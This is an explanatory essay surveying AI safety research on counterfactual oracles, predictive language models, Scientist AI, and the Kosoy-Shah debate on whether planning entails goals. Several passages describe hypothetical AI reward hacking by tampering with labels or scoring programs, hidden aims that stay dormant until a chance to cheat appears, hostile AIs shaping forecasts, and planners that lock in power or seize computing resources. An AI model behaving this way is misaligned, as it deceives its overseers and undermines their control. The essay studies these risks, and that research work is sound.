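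The labels take a lot of work to produce. If the firm asks 1,000 questions and hides 1 per cent of the answers, ten teams of five must each do a month of real work, which comes to 50 person-months. That is far less work than giving all 1,000 questions to real teams, and the managers whose answers stayed hidden can use the real reports. But the oracle gets only ten labels, which are too few to teach a system to plan, so it would have to acquire most of its ability from other data.

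Reports are also harder to compare than prices, because two equally good plans can have almost no sentences in common. A human judge could recognize that the plans were equivalent, but she would have to read the oracle's answer during training, which the design is meant to prevent.

Labels are harder to collect when projects are long or questions are rare. If the team needs a year instead of a month, the same ten labels take ten team-years, and the first takes a year to arrive. If the firm asks only 50 questions, there is a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that the draw hides none of the answers and the oracle learns nothing. Governments ask how to respond to a new kind of epidemic perhaps once in a generation. They could hide a larger share of the answers, but then they would often have to do without the oracle when they most needed it.

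Like other systems that learn by imitation, the oracle isn't rewarded for outdoing the people it predicts. Its score even falls if it reports a shorter tour than the team would have found. The firm can raise this limit by asking about a larger team or a longer study, but it must then pay for that team or study whenever an erasure happens.

The firm could instead ask what would happen if it followed a given plan, repeat this for thousands of plans and choose the one with the best forecast. That could beat any team. But to produce labels, the firm would have to carry out some of the plans while their forecasts stayed sealed, and it would again be searching for whatever scores highest. Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggested letting an oracle choose from a short list, such as a list of research projects. The funder would fund the chosen project and a random one, then reward the oracle for how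 much better its choice turned out, which people could judge as subjectively as they like. But people read the oracle's answer before the result is known, so the oracle can increase its reward by making its own choice succeed.

The version in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers only in the oracle's planning model, so users still receive every answer. Its predictions then depend on how well that model represents a world where nobody reads them. Rubi and Johannes regard the original training process as expensive and slow, and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy considers counterfactual oracles uncompetitive.

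### What hiding the answer leaves unsolved

Armstrong and O'Rourke described their designs as "both safe and useful". Dai thought this was wrong or at least misleading, because several hazards remain even if the erasures work perfectly.

An oracle learns to predict its labels, which can differ from the truth. If it predicts that a hostile government or another AI will take control of the labels, its best answer is whatever that party would reward. Dai also mentions a stranger case, in which the oracle concludes that it is in a simulation whose operators will tamper with the labels. No oracle will predict a month of teamwork exactly, and it may instead predict a team with human abilities but non-human values. Jessica Taylor had a similar worry about copying a planner. The oracle may also perform badly, perhaps dangerously, while adjusting to a change in the world. Finally, training may produce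 a model that aims at something other than answering the current question accurately.

The comments under Dai's post dealt mostly with this last hazard. Dai had argued that an oracle couldn't cheat if its answer during training went only to a simple program that measured the distance between answer and label. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the program and the label are physical things in the same world as the oracle, so its output could still affect them. He thought making them hard to hack would have the same weakness as locking up a dangerous system, because the system would still be looking for a way around the precautions.

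Another commenter replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't push a model towards this kind of cheating. It repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error on the training examples, so whether a model cheats depends on the aims it happens to have acquired. Dai replied that this didn't remove the problem. One model might try to bring its answer close to the label, while another tries to make the scoring program report a small error. They give identical answers until there is a chance to cheat, so nobody can tell them apart before then. Even the first model could reduce the distance by changing the label. The designers would need a model that tries to reduce its error while ignoring any influence it has on the label, which Dai called a rather unnatural kind of agent. He added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind about whether the design rules out reward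 hacking and self-confirming predictions.

The commenters also discussed whether a model might give up accuracy on one question to make later questions easier. Ofer imagined a training method that scrambles the model after every failure and leaves it unchanged after every success. After a very long time, this would leave a model that keeps succeeding, possibly because it makes its own later questions easier. He later agreed that this doesn't apply to gradient descent, which changes the model according to its error on the current question. Evan Hubinger still thought ordinary training could plausibly produce far-sighted models, because they may be simpler or easier to find. Myopic training, which adjusts each step only by its own immediate score, is meant to prevent this, but nobody in the discussion could show that the resulting model would optimize only for that score.

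### Several oracles at once

One commenter pointed out that hiding an oracle's answer doesn't hide what other people's oracles are forecasting. Dai vaguely agreed and asked for a specific example. Rubi and Johannes give one, in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices.

Suppose two banks each use a counterfactual oracle to forecast the price of the share in the earlier example. Each oracle predicts the price as if nobody will read its own forecast, but investors can still read the other bank's. If the other forecast is 20, investors sell and the price falls to 20, so the first oracle should also forecast 20. The same is true in reverse, so both oracles can forecast the crash and be right, even when one forecast is hidden. Hiding forecasts helps only when both are hidden at once. If each is hidden independently with a 1 per cent chance,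 that happens once in 10,000 questions. The banks could use a single draw to decide whether to hide both forecasts, but everyone else whose oracle might move the price would have to use the same draw.

A single bank could cause the same problem by asking again. Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that nobody may ask a second oracle a hidden question, because the first could then base its forecast on the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would follow this rule. People who want the answer to an important question will probably rephrase the question or break it into parts until they get one.

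They conclude that an oracle would have to predict a world in which nobody can build oracles. That world might produce useful research on AI safety, but it wouldn't produce good advice on how to delay dangerous AI. They also don't know how to train an oracle to do this, because no question ever resolves in such a world, so there are no labels.

### Language models as predictors of people

Language models seem to avoid the expense of labels, since they learn to predict text that people have already written. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers how to get plans from a model that only predicts. The prompt serves as evidence that certain text exists, and the model predicts what would appear alongside it, which the paper calls conditioning. For example, a user could supply evidence that a researcher has started a project and ask what she has produced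 a year later. To answer well, the model has to predict what she did during the year.

The prediction saves a year of work, but without that work nobody learns how the real project would have ended. The prompt can also specify only what somebody would observe, so a model asked for a report that solves a famous problem predicts a report that looks like a solution. Hubinger and colleagues therefore warn against using the predictor to search directly for actions with good predicted results. A planner that searches for the action after which cameras show the most happy people may find one that only makes people look happy on camera.

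They worried most that the model might predict the work of an AI. If a prompt asks for something no human could produce, the most likely author is an AI, and the model will write what that AI would write, whatever that AI's aims. So they limited safe requests to roughly what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, such as five years. They hoped this would be enough to help make the next, more powerful models safe. They also advised against asking for more than a model can deliver, because this makes the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the work.

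Language models raise the problem of self-confirming predictions in a different form. A model learns from text that its own predictions never influenced, so the training data can't settle whether it should allow for their effects once people use it. Hubinger and colleagues adapted the random erasure to this case. The prompt would describe people who had promised to ignore the model's answer if a certain random number came up, and would then state that it had come up. But an unlikely number might be evidence that something had tampered with the generator, and other AIs might still predict the ignored answer and react to it. The researchers thought it more promising to ask about worlds without powerful AI, such as a version of the past.

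#### The case that predictors can compete

Hubinger and colleagues were fairly optimistic about the cost of building such a system. The best models of early 2023 had used most of their computing power to learn to predict text, and they guessed that later fine-tuning mostly brought out existing abilities. If so, careful prompting would add only modestly to the cost of what companies were already doing. They acknowledged that if fine-tuning turned a predictor into something else, a company might have to change its fine-tuning or stop it. This has become a bigger concern as developers rely more on reinforcement learning that rewards measured results.

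They expected predictors to perform as well as agents up to the limit of human ability, because a predicted person can plan too. They thought the most serious obstacle was how to split a problem into steps. A language model does better on hard tasks when it writes out intermediate steps. A model predicting what a person would write will use steps that suit a person, while an agent can learn to choose steps that suit the machine. This weakens the hope that planning can be split into an easy part for people and a hard part for machines, since people may be bad at choosing where to split it. The user could prompt for a person who knows how to divide work for an AI, but that prompt also implies that AIs exist in the world the model is predicting.

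They had little evidence either way. They cited experiments in which language models similar to GPT-2 forecast world events clearly worse than pooled human experts did, and took this only as proof that the approach is possible. In their own informal trials, it seemed harder to get a serious attempt at solving the alignment problem from a model trained only to predict text than from a fine-tuned one.

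### Scientist AI

An oracle that works by predicting people can plan only as well as they can. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a predictor without that limit. Their Scientist AI would try to explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. They wanted it to help human researchers and to act as a guardrail by checking the actions of other AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, many of them at the organisation LawZero, developed the proposal into a formal argument.

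Their design treats most text in the training data only as evidence that somebody said something. If a website says a drive takes two hours, the data would record that the website said so. Whether the drive takes two hours would be a separate statement, and the system would estimate its probability from all the evidence. A user could then ask about the drive itself instead of what people would say about it. A component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements that bear on the question, like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true.

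The Scaffold, not the Predictor, makes the plans, and it is ordinary program code with rules that people can inspect. It could use the Predictor to forecast the results of several actions and then choose among them. This is much like any planner that scores candidates with a world model, except that the designers try to ensure that the model has no incentive to influence the choice. Such a planner could in principle find plans that no team of people would think of. It would also be largely autonomous, and Bengio and colleagues' argument does not cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

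#### Training without consequences

The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the consequences of its published answers don't affect the current round of training. They can enter a later dataset, but only as ordinary observations. So nobody has to hide answers or hire teams. When the Predictor estimates the effect of an answer, it treats the answer as an outside intervention. For the share, it would estimate a price of 20 if the system publishes 20 and a price of 100 if the system publishes 100. Both forecasts are self-consistent, and the Scaffold picks one by a written rule, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm.

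Before releasing an answer, the system compares the probability p of a specified harm if it answers with the probability if it stays silent. It converts both to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. The log-odds increase by 0.70 when the probability rises from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, and by 0.69 when it rises from one in a million to two in a million. A strict threshold would therefore block answers that double a negligible risk, which further reduces the system's capability.

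The main safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the harm too far even with this check in place:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The theorem groups Predictors by the size of their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C is also a billion, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards that pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem assumes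 only that C is finite. Its proof is a few lines of algebra, and the strength of the bound depends on R and C, whose sizes the theorem does not establish.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that an agent rewarded for true answers in training may still behave dishonestly in situations the training didn't cover. Bengio and colleagues accept that their Predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words. They rely partly on the Explainer to expose hidden aims, and otherwise on the argument that harmful patterns of error are rare.

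Their theorem covers harmful aims that arise inside the Predictor, but not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the interaction of several Predictors. They argue that the Predictor would be capable because, with enough computing power, its estimates approach the best ones that the data support. An autonomous planner has to work with limited computing power, so this doesn't show that Scientist AI would be competitive. The paper sets requirements for converting raw text into the new kind of data but supplies no finished method. Its case is theoretical and doesn't establish how a Scientist AI would compare with an agent on a real planning task.

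#### Reporting a range

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual answers because they describe the wrong world as soon as somebody reads them. A founder who asks about her company's chances wants to know what they are once she and her investors have seen the answer. But if announcing either 10 per cent or 90 per cent would make that number correct, an oracle that gives only one of them determines her chances.

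Heitzig proposes that the oracle report the smallest set of numbers that contains exactly the results that could follow if readers acted on any part of it or received no answer. In the experiment with 26 companies, one company would earn 6 if nobody saw a prediction. Publishing 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, publishing 7.8 leads to 8.88, and the sequence climbs towards 10.5. An oracle that may report only a continuous range would report 6 to 10.5. For the share, the range would be 98 to 100. This excludes the crash at 20 because the sequence starts from what happens without a forecast and never reaches 20. Heitzig also describes a wider set that includes every self-confirming number.

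Heitzig suggests that the Scaffold in Scientist AI could use such a rule, which would leave the Scaffold nothing to choose. A range is less convenient for planning, though. If a factory pays for itself only when profits exceed 8, its owner learns little from "6 to 10.5". Heitzig's results are also only proofs, and he leaves open how to learn the reactions the method needs. The oracle has to predict what would follow from every answer it might give, but it gets a label only for the answer it actually gives.

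## The argument that learning to plan from humans costs capability, 2019–2026

Vanessa Kosoy considers counterfactual oracles uncompetitive because they must learn to plan by predicting people. She argues that this learning takes computing power, data and caution, and that a rival with planning built in can skip it. She argued this in an exchange with Rohin Shah, about a year after he published his 2018 essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. The exchange began with whether a very intelligent machine must have goals and moved on to what people should do themselves when a machine helps them plan.

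### Whether intelligence brings goals with it

Coherence arguments show that anyone with inconsistent preferences can be led into a sure loss. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap she likes. She pays to exchange her apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple. She ends up with the apple she started with, but has spent three pennies.

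People can't expect to catch a machine much cleverer than themselves in such a mistake, because the machine could find it first. The machine will therefore look to them like an expected-utility maximiser, which gives every outcome a number and picks the action whose outcomes have the highest average number. Many people think such maximisers are dangerous.

Shah accepted that a very intelligent machine would look like a maximiser, but he showed that this reveals almost nothing about it. A policy is a rule that gives an action a for every history h of past events. For any policy, he defined a utility function:

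U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives one point for each step that matches the policy. Over 100 steps the policy scores 100, and any departure from it scores less. So every policy maximises some utility function, even the policy of a robot that only twitches. The robot doesn't try to gather money or protect its off switch. It could contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its movements.

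Kosoy accepted the proof but doubted that researchers should give up on AI with goals. She thought people would need very sophisticated long-term plans to protect themselves from other people's dangerous AI, and that the ability to make such plans was goal-directed almost by definition.

In 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Shah's essay on different grounds. He argued that training that rewards later outcomes weeds out strategies that keep returning to where they started, so the trained system behaves as if it had ranked preferences. Another commenter replied that the argument for danger needs both a reason to think a system will care about outcomes and an argument that a capable system that cares about them will seek power. In the commenter's view, Shah had shown only that mathematics can't provide the first, and developers provide it themselves when they reward measured results.

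That reading seems right. Shah wrote that nobody would build the twitching robot. He also told Kosoy that deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks on rewards, was likely to produce strongly goal-directed systems.

### Who does the hard part

Shah argued that people have goals and want help with them, so a person and an AI together must be goal-directed, but the AI alone need not be. He imagined a "genie" that does what its user means by an instruction, with the user supplying the goal.

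A common objection is that a competitive system can't wait for a human. Shah answered that the user can choose how often to give instructions. She could tell the system every minute what to do for the next minute, or tell it once to pursue forever whatever she would want if she were wiser and better informed. Fewer instructions make the system faster but leave more of the goal-directedness in the machine. Shah also expected AI to help people give better feedback with less effort, and he thought laws could reduce the competition. His answer shows that there is a range of options, but not that any of them is both safe enough and fast enough.

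Kosoy doubted any approach in which the user does a sizeable share of the planning. She didn't think planning could be split into an easy part for the user and a hard part for the machine that is "not essentially planning in itself", at least not in a way that would let the system compete with a fully autonomous planner. A machine that does the hard part would therefore be a planner and have the dangers of one.

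Shah agreed that the user shouldn't do much of the planning, though he suspected that they meant different things by "planning". In his version, the AI finds actions with good long-term consequences, while the person has the goals and may carry out the plan. Neither of them wanted to leave the hard part of planning to people, but they disagreed about whether a machine could do it without goals of its own.

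Kosoy thought that counterfactual oracles and amplified systems were the strongest counterargument to her view. Shah didn't see why, since both can find good actions and he required nothing more of them. Kosoy explained by distinguishing two kinds of agent. An intrinsically goal-directed agent's algorithm starts with all the components it needs to produce good plans. An extrinsically goal-directed agent starts without some of them and tries to learn them by emulating humans. For example, one chess program might have a search procedure built in, while another learns to look ahead by predicting what grandmasters write about their games. The two might eventually play the same moves, but Kosoy expected the second to be at a disadvantage because of how it learned.

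### Where the penalty comes from

Learning to plan from humans reduces capability partly because forecasting is hard for a system that can't tell which features matter. A planner built to cut delivery costs can ignore anything that doesn't affect them, but a system that predicts an expert's report on those costs also has to predict which facts she will notice and how she will weigh them.

Caution reduces capability further. A predictor may give some weight to what Kosoy calls a malign hypothesis, an explanation that fits all the past data but would lead to a harmful answer at a critical moment. As a safeguard, the system could answer only when all hypotheses above some probability threshold agree. Suppose a false hypothesis starts out as likely as the true one, and each useful observation halves its odds. It takes 7 such observations to fall below a threshold of 1 per cent, but 20 to fall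 below one in a million. If the hypotheses differ only in rare situations, collecting 20 useful observations may take a long time.

Kosoy also thought it plausible that a competitive AI would have to improve itself repeatedly, which might already require long-term planning. An AI still learning to plan from people would then need that skill before acquiring it.

Her last reason was what she calls an attack from the future. Suppose a system predicts what a researcher will write after ten years of work, and a hostile AI has a 2 per cent chance of taking over each year. The chance of a takeover within the ten years is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If the system bases its answer on one of those futures, the hostile AI may have written the "researcher's" report to influence people in the present. Hiding the answer, as a counterfactual oracle does, prevents self-fulfilling predictions but not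 this attack, because the hostile AI may arise for reasons unrelated to the answer.

Shorter forecasts reduce the risk. At the same yearly rate, the chance of a takeover within a week is only about 0.04 per cent. Amplification can replace one long forecast with many short ones. But Kosoy pointed out that some risk would remain, because rival projects might be close to building a dangerous AI by the time anyone could build such a system.

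These reasons are plausible, but Kosoy did not estimate the size of the penalty. She acknowledged that the need for caution also affects her own proposal.

### Worlds A, B and C

How much the penalty matters depends on what else an AI can do by the time it can emulate people. Kosoy described three possible worlds, which differ in how well an AI must be able to emulate humans before it can gain a strategic advantage, roughly enough power to get its way against everyone else. She used "long-term emulation" to mean emulation that runs faster than real time and handles a lot of information.

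| World | Which AIs can gain a strategic advantage | Systems that learn planning from people | Kosoy's alternative, Dialogic RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Even those too weak to emulate a human briefly and in a limited way | Too late to help | In trouble, perhaps fatally |
| B | Those that can emulate a human briefly, even if they can't do it for long | At a serious disadvantage | Does well |
| C | Only those that can emulate a human for a long time | Can take over the remaining work on AI safety | Also works, and builds a defence sooner |

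Suppose developers need to emulate a research team for a simulated year to find a way to control dangerous AI. In world B, someone else's AI can seize power before the emulation is good enough, while in world C the emulated team is ready by the time such an AI is possible.

Even in world C, she expected the emulated team to lose if someone released a dangerous AI with built-in planning before a defence against it existed. That AI would use its computing power more efficiently and take more risks. It might also learn from fewer examples, since running a human mind faster doesn't make it better at learning.

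### Dialogic reinforcement learning

Kosoy's own proposal is Dialogic Reinforcement Learning (Dialogic RL). The AI can plan from the start, so it doesn't have to learn planning from people, but it has no fixed goal and must learn from its user what to aim for.

The AI starts with a baseline policy, a way of behaving that its designers assume is fairly safe. It asks the user questions and builds a model of what she believes and values, including what she is unsure about. Then it plans far ahead, choosing actions that do well according to her current beliefs, updated by what it has observed. When her beliefs change, it plans again.

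People change their minds in ways that follow no simple rule, so Kosoy models the user at each moment as a separate player in a game, with her own beliefs and reward function. If the user learns more about what she already wanted, the AI counts this as an improvement and has a reason to help. If her values change, perhaps because the AI persuaded her, it counts this as a loss. If she expects to understand a decision better next month, the AI has a reason to avoid irreversible steps until then.

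This also gives some protection against attacks from the future. If a user knows that a hostile AI might one day write in her name, she will distrust some forecasts of what she will write, and the AI takes her distrust into account.

However, all this assumes that the AI can model its user accurately. If it can't, it may be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe without understanding why it shouldn't. Kosoy therefore added a second requirement, a limit on what she calls dangerousness:

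dangerousness = (expected utility of following the baseline until event S, then the best policy) − (expected utility of following the AI until event S, then the best policy)

S can be any event the AI can observe, and "best" means best according to the user's beliefs. For example, let S be a delivery firm's annual review, and suppose following the baseline until then is worth 100. If the AI improves this year's routes, following the AI might be worth 103, which gives a dangerousness of −3. If it signs a lease that saves money this year but ties the firm to a bad site for a decade, following it might be worth 90, which gives a dangerousness of 10. Because the calculation continues past S, the AI can't look safe by doing well now if it ruins later opportunities. Dangerousness must stay low for every S.

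To meet the safety requirement, the AI can test whether it predicts the user's answers to randomly chosen questions. It takes only actions that this evidence shows to be safe, and otherwise follows the baseline, which has a dangerousness of zero by definition. So an AI that can't understand its user is safe but no more useful than the baseline.

Kosoy thought the main open question was whether the limit is feasible, and she herself gave an argument that it is not. The user may need to hear both sides of a debate before answering reliably. The AI can become certain how the user would answer a question now, but it cannot become certain that further rebuttals would leave that answer unchanged.

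### Google Maps

Shah was not convinced that planning ability has to come with goals. He pointed out that Google Maps plans routes by itself, without emulating humans, yet doesn't try to gain power. It gives the driver a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. He thought an AI might find other kinds of plans in the same way.

Kosoy replied that Google Maps works entirely within a model it was given. She was talking about general intelligence, which starts with little knowledge and builds its own sophisticated models of the world. She argued that any such model implies that resources and survival help with most goals.

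Her reply shows that a general planner would know that power is useful, but not that it would seek power for itself. Suppose a firm asks a planner for the cheapest way to deliver parcels over the next ten years, and the planner only ranks plans and prints the best one. It has no reason to protect itself. But the best plan may include contracts that stop the firm's next manager from cancelling it, since cancelled plans save no money. The manager who signs them would then be seeking power by following the plan. Shah's arrangement gives the manager a chance to refuse, but this is useful only if she can recognise what the contracts do.

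Restricting a planner to a given model may not make it completely safe either. A commenter on Shah's essay described how a chess program could learn to shut down other software on its computer, even with no action for doing so. If some ways of searching filled the computer's memory, the operating system might close other programs to free some. The chess program could then search further and win more games, so training would favour those ways of searching. Another commenter replied that a programmer who thought about memory could simply limit how much the program uses. The example is hypothetical, but it suggests that a route finder's safety also depends on details outside its map.

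The two also disagreed about whether planning has a simple core. Shah doubted that anyone would find "the one true algorithm" for it. Kosoy guessed that someone could describe a good general algorithm in about 20 pages if they could refer to known algorithms for other problems. More complicated versions would run faster, but she thought the AI could soon discover those improvements itself. The question may matter a good deal to their dispute, though Kosoy didn't see how. If planning has a simple core, developers can build it in and gain little from copying people. But if planning is mostly a large collection of methods for particular situations, the record of what people have done may be the easiest place to find them.

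### Plans that people can and can't understand

Shah had wondered whether Kosoy's real objection was that a competitive AI must carry out its own plans. Kosoy said that letting the AI do this would help, because it could react faster and handle more information, but that it wasn't her main concern. She thought it made little difference who carried out a plan, since someone who follows a plan blindly without being able to understand it is just an extension of the AI. If the person can understand the plan, they can review it and then let the AI carry it out.

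The point about blind obedience is hard to dispute, because a clerk who copies 400 lines of code she can't read provides no protection against what the code does.

But someone can check a plan without understanding how the planner found it, as the dispatcher did when she compared a tour's length with a distance that no tour could beat. Kosoy suggested a similar check for her own systems, in which an AI could supply a formal proof that each action is safe and an ordinary program could verify it. Nobody would need to trust the part of the AI that proposed the action. However, a proof covers only what someone has managed to state formally.

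People can also check part of a plan. Suppose an AI produces a ten-year plan for moving a firm's depots. The manager can confirm that it stays within budget, keeps every old depot open until its replacement is ready, and gives the AI no access to the bank account. She can't confirm the demand forecasts it relies on. She can still reject some dangerous plans, so she is more than an instrument of the AI. But if the AI keeps searching until a plan passes her checks, any remaining faults will be in the parts she can't check.

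Understanding a plan is also not always enough reason to delegate it. If a depot floods in the third year, the AI carrying out the plan has to decide what to do next, and the manager hasn't approved that decision. She could let the AI carry on until something unexpected happens and then ask for a new plan, but in a business where surprises are common, this would bring back most of the delay that delegation was meant to remove.

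### How much of a person an imitator has to model

Kosoy's claim that emulation takes a lot of resources also came up in a 2019 discussion between Wei Dai and Michael Cohen, a researcher who was asking whether developers could build advanced AI just by imitating humans. Dai thought that a human imitation accurate enough to be safe was a much smaller target than human-level AI in general and needed more specific and expensive training data. He expected a crude training method to find a clever general algorithm first. That algorithm could then learn about people efficiently by itself, whereas an imitator would have to learn everything about them by the crude method.

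Cohen thought the two tasks were about equally hard, because an autonomous planner has to model the world, including the people in it, while a system that imitates a household has to model its members, including their understanding of the world. He also saw no reason why the crude method couldn't find a clever algorithm for prediction just as easily. The planner must also spend time searching for a plan after it has built its model, whereas an imitator just predicts what the person would do next.

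Dai then argued that an imitator wastes effort on irrelevant detail. A planner can model people as roughly as its task allows, but an imitator also has to learn their habitual mistakes, biases and the memories that a particular picture brings back, because all of these affect what they do. Nobody had an obvious way to make an imitator concentrate on people's values and strategic reasoning.

Cohen replied that an imitator only has to model people in the situations they will face. If their job is to watch a video and report anything suspicious, the imitator never has to work out how they would run a spy network. A planner has to consider many situations that never happen, because it compares actions it won't take.

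Cohen and Dai agreed that reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation depends on the task. Cohen conceded that reinforcement learning needs far less intelligence and data than imitation for chess, which doesn't involve modelling people. He thought its advantage was smaller in driving, which requires a rough model of other people. But he thought an AI trying to take over the world would need a good model of how people reason strategically and how to fool them, so it would need much of what an imitator needs. Dai granted this for the sake of argument, but he thought a dangerous AI could still manage with a very rough idea of human values, while a safe imitator would need an accurate one.

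Dai's strongest evidence was that reinforcement learning had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitation had. But unlike those games, many kinds of planning have no clear score and can't be practiced millions of times.

Cohen also suggested making imitators more capable by having many copies work together in a management hierarchy and decide among themselves how to divide the work. He thought this might be better than Christiano's HCH, a fixed tree of questions in which people consult copies of themselves without end, because capable managers could reorganise the team when it wasn't working.

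### Imitators with the wrong aims

David Krueger had argued in an earlier post that imitating humans might be unsafe, because a system that learns to predict people's decisions may learn to plan toward aims that people don't have. Jessica Taylor gave much the same reason in 2016.

Cohen at first took this to mean human-like planning for slightly wrong goals, which he didn't expect to be catastrophic. Krueger explained that he was worried about superhuman planning. A general method for finding the best plan may be simpler than human planning, with its shortcuts and limits, and training may favour simpler explanations.

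Cohen answered by describing a predictor that gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it after every observation. It would soon drop the hypothesis that the person is a superhuman planner with some goal, because for most goals such a planner would already be trying to take over the world, and the person isn't. Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was, because neural networks may not learn this way. He imagined a network that suddenly discovers planning in general and could be dangerous until it later learns the limits that make its planning human.

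Cohen also gave reasons why small errors about values might be harmless. An imitator that could represent how its values differed from a human's would need an accurate model of human values as well as its own, and the accurate model would make better predictions by itself. Complete indifference to human life would be an enormous error in a model of a person. And the operators would still control the system's incentives, so it would have to be very unlike a human to organise a rebellion when everyone was fairly content. These arguments are reassuring if the imitator is nearly right in all situations, but less so if it is accurate in ordinary situations and badly wrong in rare ones.

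In 2025 Cohen and Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, again defended the safety of imitation, arguing that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, questioned imitators' capability, claiming that pure imitation lacks open-ended learning, the ability to keep acquiring new knowledge and skills without a preset limit.

Suppose a manager spends a year reorganising a depot. She learns things about its staff, machines and customers that nobody knew at the start, and changes her methods because of them. A system trained on other managers' work may predict her first week well, but to predict her last week it has to learn what she learned during the year, which isn't in its training records.

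Language models can partly make up for this by using information from earlier in their prompt and by writing notes for later use. That may be enough for a day's work, but it is less clear that it can replace the expertise a person builds over a year. Developers could also keep training the imitator on new records of what people do, but then people would have to learn each new thing before the imitator could.

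### Language models and the three worlds

Language models show that imitation can be much easier than Dai expected. A model trained only to predict existing text can produce a passable page of advice on almost any subject before anyone rewards it for results. This became possible before any AI had gained a strategic advantage over humanity. World A, in which an AI can gain that advantage without being able to emulate people even briefly, therefore looks less likely than it did in 2019. It is still possible, because Kosoy was asking for accurate, reliable emulation, and a model can write like an engineer without being as reliable as one.

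Choosing between worlds B and C is harder. The main obstacle to long-term emulation is that a written plan records only a small part of the thinking behind it. A month of work may leave a ten-page report that omits most of the ideas the planner tried and dropped, so a model can learn to write such reports without learning to do the work. Speed is less of an obstacle, because language models already write much faster than people.

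Developers now use reinforcement learning on measured results to improve models first trained to predict text. This suggests that they get more from rewarding outcomes than from further imitation, which fits world B somewhat better than world C. This evidence is weak, though, because companies want useful products soon, and few have had a reason to find out how far pure imitation could go.

The resulting systems don't fit neatly into either of Kosoy's categories. They get many components of planning from human text, as an extrinsically goal-directed agent would, but training on outcomes then strengthens and changes those components. Learning from people has given these systems a head start, which counts against Kosoy's claim that emulation is an inefficient way to acquire the ability to plan. Her conclusion could still be correct, though, because a developer who stops at imitation for safety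 has to compete with others who start from the same imitation and then train for results.

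## Whether hard plans break into steps a human can check

Kosoy doubted that planning splits into an easy part for people and a hard part for a machine. Computer scientists have long studied the narrower question of how much harder it is to find a plan than to check one.

### Finding a plan and checking it

A problem in classical planning consists of a list of facts that are each true or false, a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action requires certain facts to be true beforehand and changes some facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Even a problem with only 50 facts has 2^50 possible situations, or about a million billion.

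In 1994 the computer scientist Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether such a problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all the others. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, but few researchers expect to find one.

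Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. The checker goes through the actions in order, confirms that each one is possible, updates the facts, and sees whether the goal is met at the end. This takes time roughly proportional to the length of the plan. So if the plan is short, a machine can do the hard search and the overseer can easily check the result.

But some small problems can be solved only with very long plans. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. A person can check the rule that produces the moves instead of checking every move, but not every long plan comes from a rule that people can understand.

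Hierarchical plans can be hard to check even when they are short. A hierarchical planner starts with a large task, such as relocating a depot, and uses approved methods to break it into smaller tasks until only single actions remain. Someone who sees only the final list of actions has to work out whether the approved methods could have produced it. In general this is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. The check is easy if the planner also outputs its breakdown, so an overseer has good reason to ask for it.

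These results describe the worst cases, and many everyday planning problems are easier. They also assume that every action has a known effect and that the list of facts is correct, so a plan can pass a perfect check and still fail, like the delivery route over the closed bridge. A check that is easy for a computer may also be too much for a person, since a plan with 1,000 actions and 50 facts could require 50,000 small comparisons.

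### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the 20-disk puzzle to test whether language models can carry out a very long plan. Earlier models had reliably solved the puzzle only with up to five or six disks, because small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of making 1,000 correct moves in a row, and almost no chance of making a million.

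The researchers used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call received the rules, the previous move, the current positions of the disks and a simple strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. It then wrote down the move and the new positions, which went to the next call.

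They repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

where k is the required lead. With p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting picks a wrong move about once in a billion times, so the chance of a perfect million-move run is about 99.9 per cent. With p = 0.99 it picks a wrong move about once in a million times, and the chance of a perfect run falls to about a third.

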